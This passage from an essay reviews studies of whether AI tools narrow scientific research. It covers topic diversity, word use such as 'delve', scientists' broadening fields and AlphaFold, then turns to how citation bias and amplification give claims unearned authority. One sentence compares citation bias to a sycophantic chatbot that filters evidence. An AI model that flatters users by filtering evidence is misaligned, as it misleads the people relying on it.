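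Qiu and colleagues suggest looking for lock-in within science, where both authors and reviewers may use language models and so reinforce the models' biases. Science also has unusually good records. But most of the research so far measures which subjects scientists study, not what they conclude.

In the largest of these studies, *Artificial intelligence tools expand scientists’ impact but contract science’s focus*, Hao, Xu and colleagues examined 41.3 million papers in six natural sciences from 1980 to 2025 and identified about 311,000 that used AI methods. They used a language model to place each paper in a space where similar papers are close together, then measured how wide an area a sample of papers covered. Papers that used AI covered a 4.6 per cent smaller area than other papers, and the pattern appeared in more than 70 per cent of over 200 sub-fields. Hao and colleagues attribute this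 to a shift towards research areas where data are plentiful.

*When AI Meets Science* (2026) similarly reports that, in most fields, the five most common topics make up a larger share of papers that use AI than of other papers, by about 20 percentage points.

These studies compare papers that use AI with papers that don't, so they don't show that science as a whole has narrowed. Science would narrow only if researchers gave up other subjects to work with AI, and AI papers made up 0.75 per cent of the papers that Hao and colleagues examined. Most of the period also predates chatbots, and the common methods included older statistical techniques, which a scientist can use to sort images, for example, without deferring to a model's opinions.

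Bekkerman, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Have Not Yet Transformed Science*, looked for changes over time in 2.5 million papers from 2015 to 2025. They measured the variety of topics by how little the vocabularies of two randomly chosen papers overlap. In physics and mathematics, this variety hardly changed. In computer science it fell steadily, but the decline began long before the release of ChatGPT in late 2022 and has slowed slightly since 2021. Bekkerman and colleagues attribute the decline to the field's growing concentration on deep learning and related methods.

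Much of the faster fall in variety that appeared in the health and life sciences after 2022 came from standard statements about licences, data and author roles, which journals increasingly include in every paper. A theory of AI-driven narrowing would predict the same pattern. After Bekkerman and colleagues removed 105 stock phrases, the trend came much closer to the steady trends in physics and mathematics. The same problem could affect any study that infers a loss of ideas from the growing similarity of texts, including the analysis of WildChat.

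Bekkerman and colleagues found that language models had affected scientists' choice of words. Of 14,484 common words, 796 became significantly more frequent after 2022. Once rare, "delve" peaked in 2024 and declined sharply in 2025. The decline could reflect changes in the models, growing awareness that the word was a sign of AI writing, or both. A habit that spread through a model could evidently fade within a year or so, although beliefs are harder to give up than words.

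Individual scientists have broadened their work, according to *Scientific exploration, collaboration and labor division in the large language model era* (Zheng, Hong and colleagues, 2026), which followed 775,323 scientists, mainly in biomedical fields. The average number of fields in which a scientist published rose from 2.3 in 2022 to 2.8 in 2025, about 16 per cent above the earlier trend. Papers within the major fields also became less concentrated on a few topics.

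Zheng and colleagues don't claim that language models caused the broadening. Scientists whose recent papers showed strong signs of AI writing had already worked in more fields than others before 2022, and the gap then widened. Adventurous researchers may have been keener to try the new tools. Even so, widespread narrowing would have produced the opposite overall trend.

The effect may depend on what an AI system provides. AlphaFold, a system that predicts the shapes of proteins, supplies information where there was none before. In *How Artificial Intelligence Shapes Science*, Hill and Stein (2026) found that basic research on proteins without a known structure grew by 15 to 40 per cent relative to research on proteins that already had one. They found no such shift in early-stage drug development. Researchers kept determining structures by experiment at almost the same rate, whereas in the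 model of knowledge collapse a source of good answers stops people from gathering evidence.

### How citations give a claim authority

Citations come closer to recording what scientists believe, because an author usually cites a paper in support of a claim. In 2009, Greenberg analysed the citations behind a biomedical claim and argued that they can give it an authority its evidence doesn't justify. *Pulmonary Metastasectomy for Colorectal Cancer* quotes the three mechanisms he identified:

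- Citation bias: authors neglect papers that weaken or refute the claim.
- Amplification: papers that contain no data on the claim repeat it and add to its apparent support.
- Invention: authors turn a hypothesis into a fact merely by citing it as one.

Citation bias, amplification and invention all have counterparts in the formal models. Citation bias filters evidence, as a sycophantic chatbot does. Amplification is a form of double counting. Suppose one small trial supports a treatment, ten reviews cite the trial, and twenty later papers each cite three of the reviews. A reader can then follow sixty citation paths from the later papers, but they all end at the same trial. Invention resembles the growth of claimed precision, because each author states the claim a little more firmly than it was stated in the source.

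The same review describes a citation network that Fiorentino and colleagues built with Greenberg's method from papers on surgery to remove bowel cancer that has spread to the lungs. Of its 72 papers, 51 are follow-up studies of the operation and the rest are papers those studies cite. The follow-up studies cited each other heavily, but a paper by Åberg and colleagues that questioned whether the operation works received only two citations.

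Greenberg describes such patterns as information cascades, but they can be less fragile than cascades among careful reasoners, which are fragile because everyone sees each new piece of public evidence. Åberg's paper was public, but anyone who relied on the other papers' references would rarely have come across it. A belief can therefore survive publicly available contrary evidence if few people pass it on.

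This is closer to lock-in than a fall in the variety of topics is, since it involves a specific claim and evidence against it. But a count of citations doesn't show whether the operation works, or how surgeons would have reacted to Åberg's evidence if they had read it. A citation network also can't show whether the profession later corrected a claim. Finding that out would require better trials, then a record of whether papers and medical practice changed in response.

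Scientists have one advantage over chatbot users because their references let others trace a claim to its source. *Micropublications* proposes a format that would make this easier by linking each claim to the data and methods behind it, so that a computer could follow the links. A reader who learned that sixty citation paths all led to one trial could then count that trial only once.
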